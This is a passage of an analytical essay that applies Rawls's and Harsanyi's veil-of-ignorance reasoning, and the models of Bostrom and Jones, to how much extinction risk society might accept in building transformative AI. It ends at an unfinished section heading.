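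The difference can change which society comes out best. Suppose that everyone is cautious about their own well-being, so that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. In one society Ann has a well-being of 100 and Bob has 0, and in another they both have 36. Total well-being is higher in the first society, at 100 compared with 72. But the sum of the square roots is 10 in the first and 12 in the second, so Harsanyi's formula with equal weights favours the second. Someone could therefore accept all of his premises and still not rank societies by total well-being.

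The other part of the objection concerns the weights. The theorem doesn't rule out counting Ann's utility twice as heavily as Bob's, so Weymark (1991) describes Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. Equal weights aren't enough to treat people equally, because each person's utility scale comes from their own choices and the scales have no common unit. Harsanyi later added an axiom that society must treat individuals equally. Karni and Weymark (2023) obtain equal weights from an impartiality axiom after rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. This rescaling treats the gap between the best and worst outcomes as equally important for each person, which is a substantial moral assumption if some people have much more at stake than others.

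Greaves accepts the objection about weights but defends Harsanyi on well-being, calling that dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory, people could say that one life was going better than another, but "well-being" had no settled numerical meaning. Harsanyi gave it one, so in her view he wasn't confusing two quantities.

Fleurbaey and Mongin start instead with a traditional utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Then the relative sizes of each person's gains and losses must be the same whether measured in well-being or in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and anyone who meets the premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. They conclude that Harsanyi's argument was incomplete rather than flawed. But their assumption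 excludes the square-root case, so it won't persuade someone who thinks that people can reasonably be cautious about well-being itself.

Greaves may be right that the dispute is about the meaning of a word. But a society that follows Harsanyi still has to decide which scale's numbers to add, because Ann and Bob's unequal society has a higher total on one scale and a lower total on the other.

### Equal chances and other people's ends

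Rawls went through the equal-chances argument before he criticised it. He imagines a newcomer choosing which of several societies to join. At first the newcomer knows his talents and can estimate what position he would reach in each. Rawls gradually removes this knowledge until the newcomer doesn't know his abilities, his preferences or how the societies are organised, and assumes he is equally likely to be anyone. The formula hardly changes, but by the end its probabilities no longer depend on any facts. Rawls complained that the parties "carry on with probabilistic calculations as if information had not run out".

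Harsanyi replied that the equal chances can be read either as applying the principle of insufficient reason or as expressing the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. The second reading answers Rawls's complaint, since nobody needs evidence about society to decide to count people equally. But it makes the veil less informative, because equal weighting is then a moral premise that Harsanyi put into the model rather than a conclusion that self-interested people would reach by thinking about their chances.

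Rawls's other objection was that a party can't value each life by the standards of the person living it. A woman who works out the expected utility of changing careers values every possible result by her own preferences. But in Harsanyi's formula each utility reflects a different person's preferences, so the sum doesn't reflect any single set of aims.

Harsanyi answered that we have to see things from other people's point of view to judge policies fairly. For example, a college deciding whether to serve a lot of fish in a dormitory should ask whether the students like fish rather than whether the bursar does. To compare two people's satisfaction, he said, we imagine having the other person's tastes, upbringing and circumstances, and assume that human psychology is otherwise much the same in everyone. He admitted that nobody can test this assumption directly, but pointed out that we rely on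 a similar one when we believe that other people have feelings.

This works well enough for fish, because the bursar can imagine enjoying a meal he dislikes. But a devout believer may not be able to put a value on life as a contented atheist, since by her present standards that life would be a failure. The problem is smaller for something almost everyone wants, such as staying alive, and Rawls agreed that basic goods may be worth about as much to one person as to another. But people still differ in what they would risk their lives for, and a party in Harsanyi's model has to average over those differences too.

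Harsanyi believed that his model and Rawls's rested on almost the same assumptions, and that Rawls had made a "technical mistake" in choosing maximin. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute*, argues that they were modelling different moral ideals, that their dispute is not primarily about decision theory, and that neither won it. The two set-ups fit this reading. Harsanyi gives each party an equal chance of being in anyone's position, which weights everyone's interests equally, so large enough gains to some people can outweigh a heavy loss to someone else. Rawls's parties must agree to terms that each could honour in any position, so the terms have to be acceptable to whoever does worst.

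If Moehler is right, one can't choose between these ideals by proving theorems about rational choice. Decision theory still matters, though, once someone has chosen. A person who prefers Rawls's ideal has a reason to ask what the worst-off could accept, but that alone doesn't justify treating a one-in-a-million chance of disaster as certain.

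## Does the veil hide only who one is, or also what will happen?

Behind the veil, a party considering the AI gamble doesn't know whether she belongs to the better-off nine-tenths of her society or the worse-off tenth, and she doesn't know whether the project will succeed. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, calls the first self-locating risk and the second worldly risk.

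The veil causes only the chooser's uncertainty about her position. When it lifts, she may learn that she is a forty-year-old nurse with two children, but she still won't know whether the AI will kill her.

Rawls hid people's positions to stop them from proposing principles that favor themselves, but knowing the risk of extinction would not help anyone do that. If the risk is 5%, it is 5% for both a nurse and her landlord, so neither can use the figure to get better terms from the other. People behind the veil also keep their general knowledge, including science, so they would know about any good evidence that, say, one in twenty AI systems of a certain kind would escape control.

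Rawls does hide some facts about the parties' society, such as its politics and its level of civilisation, so they couldn't tell whether their own AI companies were careful or reckless. This matters little if they are choosing a standing rule, because the rule can specify how much risk is acceptable, and people can apply it once they know the facts of their own case.

### Two readings of maximin

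The party doesn't know who she is or what will happen, so "the worst outcome" can mean two things. One is the worst position across all possible events. On this worst-outcome reading of maximin, she must forgo AI if the probability of extinction is above zero, even one in a trillion, because death (0) is worse than the hard life of the worse-off tenth (2).

Or she can use the probability *p* for events and keep maximin for positions. A worse-off person gets 10 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected utility of that position is 10(1 − *p*) if society builds, compared with 2 if it forgoes building. The better-off do better under either option, so this is the worst position. On this worst-position reading, building is better if *p* is below 80%. When *p* is 10%, for example, the worst position is worth 9 if society builds and 2 if it doesn't.

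Rawls's remarks on maximin give some support to the worst-outcome reading. The columns in his table of gains and losses stand for any circumstances outside the chooser's control, including an AI disaster. The party is also a single self-interested person. Nebel argues that such a person has no reason to treat uncertainty about who she is differently from uncertainty about what will happen, because she cares only about how well she might do and how likely that is.

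But Rawls recommended maximin for people who can't estimate probabilities, and parties who know *p* can estimate the probabilities of events, though not their own chances of being rich or poor. The difference principle also compares what each group can expect over a whole life, not the worst thing that could happen to any of its members. If it compared worst outcomes, it would rate every tax system the same, because a young worker might die in a scaffolding collapse under any of them.

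The same problem affects the AI case. The worst-outcome reading favours forgoing AI only because the table assigns no risk to forgoing. Suppose there were a one-in-a-billion chance that an asteroid would kill everyone in a society without AI. The worst outcome would then be 0 under both options, and leximin would break the tie by the next-worst outcome, which is 10 for building and 2 for forgoing. Adding this tiny risk would therefore change the rule's verdict from prohibiting AI at any risk of extinction to requiring it at any risk short of certainty.

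Rawls's purpose also fits the worst-position reading better. He objected to imposing sacrifices on a few people so that many others could have more. If AI kills everyone, nobody has gained at anyone else's expense. A party may still have good reason to fear that event, but it isn't the kind of unfairness the difference principle was meant to prevent.

So the worst-position reading has better support when the parties know *p*. But it is not a cautious rule. The better-off have a utility of 10 without AI and an expected utility of 20(1 − *p*) with it, so they lose from the gamble once *p* is above 50%. At 70%, the rule would require society to build AI, even though expected utility would fall from 10 to 6 for nine-tenths of the population and rise from 2 to 3 for the remaining tenth. Rawls accepts this kind of trade when the better-off are giving up income. He might well refuse it when they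 are risking their lives, since he puts basic rights before the difference principle. But the difference principle alone gives no protection against that risk here, because the people it favours have the least to lose.

### Three hazards and one lottery

Harsanyi's party combines uncertainty about who she is and about what will happen in a single lottery. If an event has probability *p* and there are *n* people, the probability that it happens and she is a particular person is *p*/*n*, as Nebel explains. If the event kills everyone, she adds up *n* of these probabilities, so her probability of dying in it is *p*. If it kills only some people, she adds up fewer. From the sum she learns how likely she is to die, but not how many others would die with her.

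Compare three hazards for a world of eight billion people.

| Hazard | Each person's chance of dying | Number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gamble: everyone dies or nobody does | 10% | 8 billion with a probability of 10%, otherwise none |
| Death lottery: a randomly chosen tenth die for certain | 10% | 800 million |
| Separate risks: each person runs an independent 10% risk | 10% | almost certainly within about 100,000 of 800 million |

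Only the shared gamble carries a serious risk of extinction. But a party who cares only about her own life has a 90% chance of surviving each of the three, so if survivors' lives are equally good in each case, she has no reason to prefer one to another. Maximin wouldn't change this, because she could die in any of them.

In practice survivors would not be equally well off. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each has the same chance of surviving however they split up, but if they all take the same plane, none of them will have to mourn the others. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, quote this case and contrast it with the practice of keeping the American president and vice-president on separate planes to avoid losing both at once.

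A party behind the veil is more like a member of Schelling's family. Rawls's parties take no interest in one another while they choose, but he allows that they may find they love other people once the veil lifts. Nearly every survivor of the death lottery would lose friends or relatives, while the shared gamble would leave no bereaved survivors. A self-interested party therefore has some reason to prefer the shared gamble, even though it could end humanity.

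### Should the difference matter?

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's approach overlooks fairness. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) presents Diamond's example with two people, Ann and Bob, and a prize. Whoever gets the prize has a utility of 4 and the other has 0. The total is 4 whether we give the prize to Ann or toss a coin for it, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the two options equally. A party behind the veil who is equally likely to be Ann or Bob is also indifferent, since she has a 50% chance of the prize in both cases. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

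One reply is that the utilities leave out fairness. If it is better for Bob to lose a fair toss than to be passed over, his utility shouldn't be 0 in both cases. Fleurbaey notes that the philosopher John Broome defends including fairness in this way.

Diamond's objection would matter if a hazard threatened a particular tenth of humanity, such as everyone in one region. A party behind the veil would rate that hazard the same as the death lottery, although the people living there would have a serious complaint. But the objection is no reason to think extinction especially bad, because the shared gamble gives everyone the same chance of surviving.

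The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that sharing risks equally can conflict with avoiding catastrophes. He proved that anyone who prefers to share risks equally must be willing to gamble over the number of deaths. Suppose Ann has a 20% risk of dying and Bob has none. If we instead give each of them an independent 10% risk, the chance that nobody dies rises from 80% to 81%, but there is now a 1% chance that both die. Someone who wants above all to avoid the worst result therefore has a reason to leave the whole risk with Ann.

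Rheinberger and Treich point out that Keeney's theorem assumes independent risks, so it doesn't apply directly to the shared gamble, where everyone lives or dies together. But concern for equality is still a reason to prefer the shared gamble, because everyone runs the same risk beforehand and has the same fate afterwards, while the death lottery leaves some people alive and others dead.

Studies disagree about whether people want to avoid catastrophes for their own sake. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), people compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of *N* with an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each person. Most showed an aversion to catastrophe, which favours the certain death. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed a larger group of studies and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it. In one by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff,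 at least 70% of participants chose a gamble over a fixed number of deaths. But most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 hypothetical deaths, so they are weak evidence about extinction.

Fleurbaey argues more directly against treating catastrophes as especially bad. He thinks we should judge risky situations by how well-being will finally be distributed. When we toss a coin for Ann and Bob's prize, each has an expected utility of 2, the same as if we gave them 2 each. But we know before the toss that one of them will end up with 4 and the other with 0. Someone who cares about equality can therefore prefer to give them 2 each, even though neither of them would mind the toss.

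When everyone will share the same fate, this reason for overriding people's own expected utilities disappears. Fleurbaey says the population is then like one person taking a risk.

Fleurbaey replaces each possible distribution with the equal level of utility that would be just as good, then takes the expected value of those levels. One way to find the equal level is to average the square roots of people's utilities and square the result. Suppose survivors have a utility of 10 and the dead have 0. In the death lottery, the average square root is 0.9 × √10, so the equal level is 8.1. In the shared gamble, the equal level is 10 with 90% probability and 0 with 10% probability, so the expected value is 9. His method therefore ranks a 10% risk of extinction above the certain loss of a tenth of humanity.

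A stronger aversion to inequality wouldn't make his approach more cautious about the AI gamble. At the extreme, only the worst-off person in each event counts, and the approach takes the expected value. For the AI table this gives 10(1 − *p*) for building and 2 for forgoing, the same figures as the worst-position reading of maximin.

Fleurbaey admits that it seems odd to find all-or-nothing hazards more acceptable. He suggests that people resist this conclusion because they worry that a catastrophe in one generation will prevent the next ones from existing. He calls this worry an illusion in his model, where the population is fixed and already includes everyone relevant. That is a good answer for a plane crash, but not for extinction, which would prevent later generations from existing.

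Another possibility is to build an aversion to catastrophe into the formula, as Bommier and Zuber (2008) do in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* Suppose a life is worth 1 and a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die. Rheinberger and Treich calculate that the formula gives this gamble a value of 1 − *ε*/2, compared with 1 if exactly one of them is sure to die. A positive *ε* therefore makes simultaneous deaths count as worse. But someone has to choose *ε*, and a self-interested party has no reason to make it positive, since her own chance of living is 50% in both cases.

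### What would make extinction worse for a party?

If extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, its extra badness must come from what the parties care about or who they are.

Rawls suggested that the parties could be heads of families who want their descendants to do well. Suppose a party values her own life at 10 and the survival of her family line at 5. In the shared gamble she has a 90% chance of keeping both, for an expected utility of 13.5. In the death lottery she has a 90% chance of living, and some of her family will almost certainly survive whether she does or not, so her expected utility is about 9 + 5 = 14. She now prefers the death lottery, provided that the grief of surviving it lowers her expected utility by less than 0.5.

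The same could be true of a scientist who wants others to finish her work, or a believer who hopes her religion will continue. It is less clear how much weight such concerns deserve behind the veil, because the parties don't know whether they have them, and Rawls didn't want a theory of justice to depend on strong natural affection between people.

The two hazards could also differ for the parties if the parties included people who might live in later generations. The death lottery would leave 7.2 billion people alive to have children, and later generations would follow. The shared gamble carries a 10% chance that no later generation ever lives. A party who might turn out to be one of those later people would have much more to fear from the shared gamble, if a party can reasonably fear never existing.

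## How much extinction risk would expected utility accept?

A party who follows Harsanyi needs only the average utility of each possible result in the build-or-forgo table. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2, or 9.2, if society forgoes transformative AI, 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10, or 19, if it builds it and succeeds, and 0 if the project fails. Building therefore has an expected utility of 19(1 − *p*), which is higher than 9.2 when:

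*p* < 1 − 9.2/19, or about 52%

This is the break-even risk, the probability of extinction at which the party is indifferent between building advanced AI and forgoing it. The calculation includes only people who are already alive.

More generally, if the average utility is *F* when society forgoes AI and *B* when it builds AI successfully, the break-even risk is 1 − *F*/*B*. If AI made life 10% better, a risk of up to 9% would be acceptable. If it made life twice as good, the limit would be 50%, and if ten times as good, 90%. Because the break-even risk depends only on *F*/*B*, two people who both maximise expected utility can accept very different risks even if they disagree only about how good life with AI would be.

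If the utilities come from people's choices between gambles, as Harsanyi's do, the formula is also partly circular. The table's utilities already imply that the better-off would accept a risk of death of up to 50% and the worse-off up to 80%, and the 52% is a weighted average of the two. If the better-off would accept only 5%, their utility with successful AI would be about 10.5 instead of 20, and society's break-even risk would fall to 12%. That is still more than twice the risk that the better-off, who are nine-tenths of the population, would take for themselves.

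So the formula only combines the attitudes people already have to the gamble. To decide what their attitude should be, they need some idea of what AI would give them. Bostrom measures the benefit in years of life, while economists have mostly started with consumption.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom estimates that people alive today have 40 years left on average, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that superintelligence would cure ageing and permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so the average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the break-even risk is about 97%. He considers this estimate conservative, since superintelligence might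 also prevent many accidents and infections.

His general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Launching is better than never launching if:

*p* < 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the annual risk of death without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the annual risk after a successful launch. The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. Someone with a constant annual risk of death *m* can expect to live another 1/*m* years, so *q*₀/*m*₀ and *q*₁/*m*₁ are quality-adjusted life expectancies, which play the same roles as *F* and *B*.

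The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the longer life. Also doubling the quality of each year would raise the cut-off only to 98.6%. But if superintelligence added just 20 years, perhaps because it failed to stop ageing, the cut-off would fall to 1 − 40/60, or one-third. Doubling the quality of life would then raise it to two-thirds.

At a risk of 97%, the launch gives each person an expected 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, two more than they have now. Bostrom notes that *p* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. On that reading, maximizing expected years would mean killing 97% of people for certain if each survivor then lives for 1,400 years. A party behind the veil who cared only about her expected years would accept this, because a 3% chance of being a survivor also gives her 42 expected years. This is a good reason to doubt that expected years are all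 she should care about.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes high risks seem more reasonable. He imagines a heart patient who can expect to live several more months without an operation and many years if it works. The right decision depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much they care about distant years, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon become available.

The comparison correctly implies that forgoing AI would not make anyone safe from death. Bostrom's figures are proportional to those of a patient with six months to live who could gain another 17 years. But six months is too short to raise a child or finish a career, while 40 years is long enough for both. A person could reasonably take a large risk if she had six months left and refuse the same risk if she had 40 years.

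### Caring less about later years

Bostrom agrees that an extra decade may be worth less to someone who would otherwise live to 1,390 than to someone who would otherwise live to 30, and notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore uses a standard formula from economics with a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of research on health. This makes a life's value proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. The now-or-never cut-off falls only to about 93%.

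Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss, but she would accept a 39% risk of immediate death to double her remaining life. Many people are surely more cautious. Going from 40 years to 1,400 takes about five doublings. A person who would risk at most 10% for each doubling should accept up to 42% for the whole increase, while one who would risk at most 1% should accept only 5%. The cut-off therefore depends heavily on how much risk a person would take to double her remaining life, and nobody has faced a choice that would reveal this.

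Bostrom also considers the view that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little, which would favour waiting much longer before launching superintelligence. He rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people want to stay alive, but it doesn't show that they would have risked their middle age to live for centuries.

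Discounting makes a larger difference. If people care 3% less about each successive year, Bostrom's death rates give about 18 discounted years of life without superintelligence and 33 with it. The cut-off falls from 97% to about 44%, or 72% if life also becomes twice as good. It isn't obvious that a party behind the veil should discount her own life this way, since she has no reason to think that being happy at 60 matters less than being happy at 30. But people often care less about their distant future, so a calculation that uses their actual preferences has to include discounting.

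### When waiting is possible

These cut-offs assume that society must launch now or never, but most of Bostrom's models allow it to wait for safety research.

Suppose the risk is 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18%, which saves an expected 2% of the population. During that year about 2.5% of people die, and four-fifths of them, or 2%, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss are about equal, so this is roughly the point at which society should stop waiting. In Bostrom's simplest model, the exact point comes when the risk reaches:

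(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, society should launch once the risk falls to about 19%, which takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50%. If research halves the risk every year, society should wait until the risk is about 3%, which takes slightly less than four years from the same starting point. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, society should launch immediately at any risk below about 69%, because too many people would die before the technology became much safer.

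So even someone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years shouldn't accept a 97% risk of extinction when a delay would reduce it quickly. Discounting usually favours waiting even longer, but it can favour launching sooner if life after the launch would be much better, since impatient people don't want to put off the improvement.

Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research will speed up once researchers have a sufficiently advanced system to study, then slow down after they solve the easier problems. In these models, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, the deployment date should depend on the results. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch.

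He also says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody fully controls the timing of AI development, and a badly run pause could move the work to less careful countries, push it into military programmes or become a permanent ban.

### What growth can buy

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, starts with money instead of years. He gives a year of life with consumption *c* a utility of:

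*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*)/(1 − *γ*), or *ū* + log *c* when *γ* = 1

The curvature *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Death has a utility of 0, and the constant *ū* makes being alive better than death. Jones chooses *ū* so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption to an average American, because typical estimates put a year of life at about $250,000 and annual consumption at about $40,000. The $250,000 estimate comes from valuing a life at around $10 million. In a follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he points out that at this value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person.

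If today's consumption is 1 and *γ* is 2, the formula becomes *u* = 7 − 1/*c*, and utility today is 6. Doubling consumption raises utility to 6.5 and multiplying it by ten raises utility to 6.9, but utility never exceeds 7. People therefore have at most one unit of utility to gain from getting richer and six to lose by dying. If their consumption would otherwise stay the same, even unlimited wealth can't justify a risk of more than 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling, so enough wealth can justify any risk short of certainty.

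The value of *γ* makes a large difference in Jones's first model. AI increases consumption by 10% for each year that it runs, with a 1% annual risk of extinction. Jones made these figures up for illustration. With logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With *γ* at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society shouldn't run the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

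In Jones's second model, society takes a single immediate risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He calculates the highest acceptable risk for different benefits.

| Curvature *γ* | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
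| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2, going from rapid growth to infinite consumption raises the cut-off by only about two percentage points. The cut-off is half the 14% ceiling because people would have got richer even without AI.

Longer life has a much greater effect because Jones limits how good a single year can be but adds up the years without limit. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. After discounting at 1% a year, the increase is from 50 years to 67, which would justify a 25% extinction risk even if AI added nothing to consumption. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. His planner also counts people born later, but the figures would be the same if he ignored births and discounted living people's futures by 1% a year.

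Both Jones and Bostrom get high cut-offs for cautious people by assuming that AI will greatly extend life and that people will value the extra years nearly as much as the ones they already expect. If either assumption is false, Jones's figures for growth alone are the better guide, and for *γ* of 2 or 3 they are all below 8%. Jones cautions in Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that none of his results are predictions or recommendations.

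### A much lower limit

*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches more cautious conclusions with a similar model. It compares 1.75% annual growth without transformative AI to 30% in an economy run by an AI that shares human goals. At a discount rate of 3%, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% with logarithmic utility. It falls to 0.28% with a curvature of 1.5, which the paper treats as realistic, and to about 0.001% with a curvature of 2. With a curvature of 0.7, any risk short of certainty is acceptable.

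The paper's results differ from Jones's mostly because it places a higher value on staying alive. It sets utility to 0 at a minimum level of consumption, instead of choosing a constant to match estimates of the value of life. Its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Using Jones's figures for American consumption, this would value a life at about $700 million instead of $10 million.

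Changing only that value, to Jones's six, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The lower figure is therefore poor evidence that expected utility rules out all but tiny risks. It would be right for people who valued their lives as highly as it assumes, but the usual estimates suggest that people value their lives less.

The paper also calculates how much consumption a planner should give up to remove the risk. With logarithmic utility and the same growth and discount rates, she should give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year becomes eight times as large in about seven years, so she is in effect accepting a seven-year delay in getting rich. A planner can thus be willing to take a 45% risk if she has no alternative and still be willing to give up a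 great deal to avoid a 10% risk.

### What living people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for considering only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish the idea that the enormous number of people who could live in the future should influence what we do now. Bostrom says openly that he has left these people out and will consider them in later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour a rapid launch and then say that they aren't his recommendations.

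In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this restriction as a complete moral view, but that it could be part of one and its implications are worth working out. This is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the surgery comparison, which he offers as the right way to think about superintelligence. The comparison leaves out the feature that distinguishes extinction from an ordinary death. If a heart patient dies in surgery, her children can still grow up and have children of their own, but extinction would leave no next generation.

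Leaving out future people also doesn't settle how much living people care about them. Häggström says he cares about future generations, and other critics have pointed out that people want their children to have good lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom discusses only concern for other living people. He thinks its effects may roughly cancel out, because grandparents who care about their grandchildren have a reason to favour a later launch, and grandchildren who care about their grandparents have a reason to favour an earlier one. The effects don't cancel out for people's hopes for humanity after their own deaths, because extinction would disappoint those hopes and a later launch would not.

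Expected utility can include such hopes. Suppose humanity's survival is worth an extra *K* to each living person, whether or not society builds AI. The break-even risk for the build-or-forgo table is then 1 − (9.2 + *K*)/(19 + *K*), or 9.8/(19 + *K*). If *K* is 5, the break-even risk falls from 52% to 41%. It falls below 10% only if *K* is more than 79, which is over eight times the average value of people's own lives without AI. Bostrom doubts that people care that much about distant generations, since governments spend much more on the current population. But spending on pensions and hospitals is weak evidence of what people would sacrifice to prevent extinction, because they rarely have to choose between the two goals.

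Häggström also expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but if he is right, a follower of Harsanyi can't assign much extra utility to such a long life, because utilities are supposed to represent people's preferences. Harsanyi wanted to use the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned carefully, however, so a defender of Bostrom could reply that people underestimate how good a long and healthy life would be. Häggström regards overriding their refusal on these grounds as paternalism, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

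Other critics object to the alternatives Bostrom compares. Medicine might extend life considerably without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of less powerful AI. If it reduced the annual risk of death from 2.5% to 1%, the now-or-never cut-off would fall only from 97% to 93% without discounting, but from 44% to 23% at a discount rate of 3%. Bostrom models the extreme case in which the death rate falls to its post-superintelligence level before anyone launches superintelligence. At a 3% discount rate, the best pauses become only moderately longer because most of the safety gains come early. At 1.5%, they can become very long. But he doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is, and a young person's decision could depend on that likelihood.

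Failure might also be worse than death. Some critics worry that a powerful AI, or the people who control it, could keep others alive in terrible conditions. If failure is as bad as success is good, with a utility of −19 instead of 0, the break-even risk in the table falls from 52% to 26%.

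## Does the AI gamble meet the conditions under which Rawls recommended maximin?

Rawls recommended maximin only under special conditions. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned those conditions into a test for public policy. Under precautionary principles, which appear in many environmental laws and treaties, governments should guard against serious harm before scientists are certain it will happen. Gardiner wanted a version that wouldn't forbid everything that might conceivably go wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he kept Rawls's three conditions: probabilities are unreliable, people care little about further gains, and the alternatives have unacceptable outcomes. He added that the outcomes must be realistic. The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable to people.

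Gardiner imagines a choice between an option that will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and one that will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, you should take the second option, since an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. He thinks climate change also meets Rawls's conditions for using maximin, because nobody can give reliable probabilities for the damage, which may be catastrophic, and the world economy can afford to cut emissions. He thinks one could reasonably say the same of genetically modified crops, which suggests that new technologies can meet the conditions too easily.

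*A Core Precautionary Principle* has critics on both sides. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution and a handful of practices from navigation match their intuitions better. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more worried about too much precaution. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though he makes exceptions. Still, Gardiner's conditions are nearly the same as Rawls's, so a follower of Rawls who wants to use maximin to rule out advanced AI has to show that these conditions hold.

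### What people know about the odds

Informed people disagree greatly about the risk of extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the 5th percentile of their estimates was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

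The survey, from February 2026, asked attendees at a summit on existential security about the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer among the 59 who agreed to share their responses was 25%. But people who dismiss the danger seldom go to such summits, and the figure also covers outcomes in which humanity permanently loses power but survives. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of extinction, put the risk well above all these figures.

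Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts are closer together for smaller disasters than for extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event could be a very expensive cyberattack that kills nobody, so we can infer little about extinction from these figures.

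A range from one in a million to 37% may mean that there is no reliable basis for an estimate. Sunstein thinks AI may be such a case. He doubts that anyone has grounds for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Harsanyi would answer that society's decision will imply some estimate, whether or not anyone states it. Sunstein points out that one could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors behave when they hear a mysterious noise, but this wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds.

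Estimates of AI risk are poor but not worthless. Stefánsson (2018) notes in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that people who can't put a number on a risk can often still compare two risks. For example, they can judge that an AI system that keeps failing its safety tests is more dangerous than one that passes them.

How much people need to know about the risk also depends on the decision. In the build-or-forgo table, expected utility favours building AI whenever the risk is below 52%, so people whose estimates are one in a million and 37% should agree on what to do. But one of Jones's cut-offs, for an AI that only speeds up economic growth, is about 5%. That lies between the two estimates, so the disagreement matters much more. By 2001 Rawls required only that probabilities be absent to a significant degree, and the AI gamble probably meets that weaker condition when the cut-off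 is 5%.

However, some arguments for focusing on the worst case do not depend on ignorance. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from the view that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when people know the probabilities.

### Is extinction a realistic possibility?

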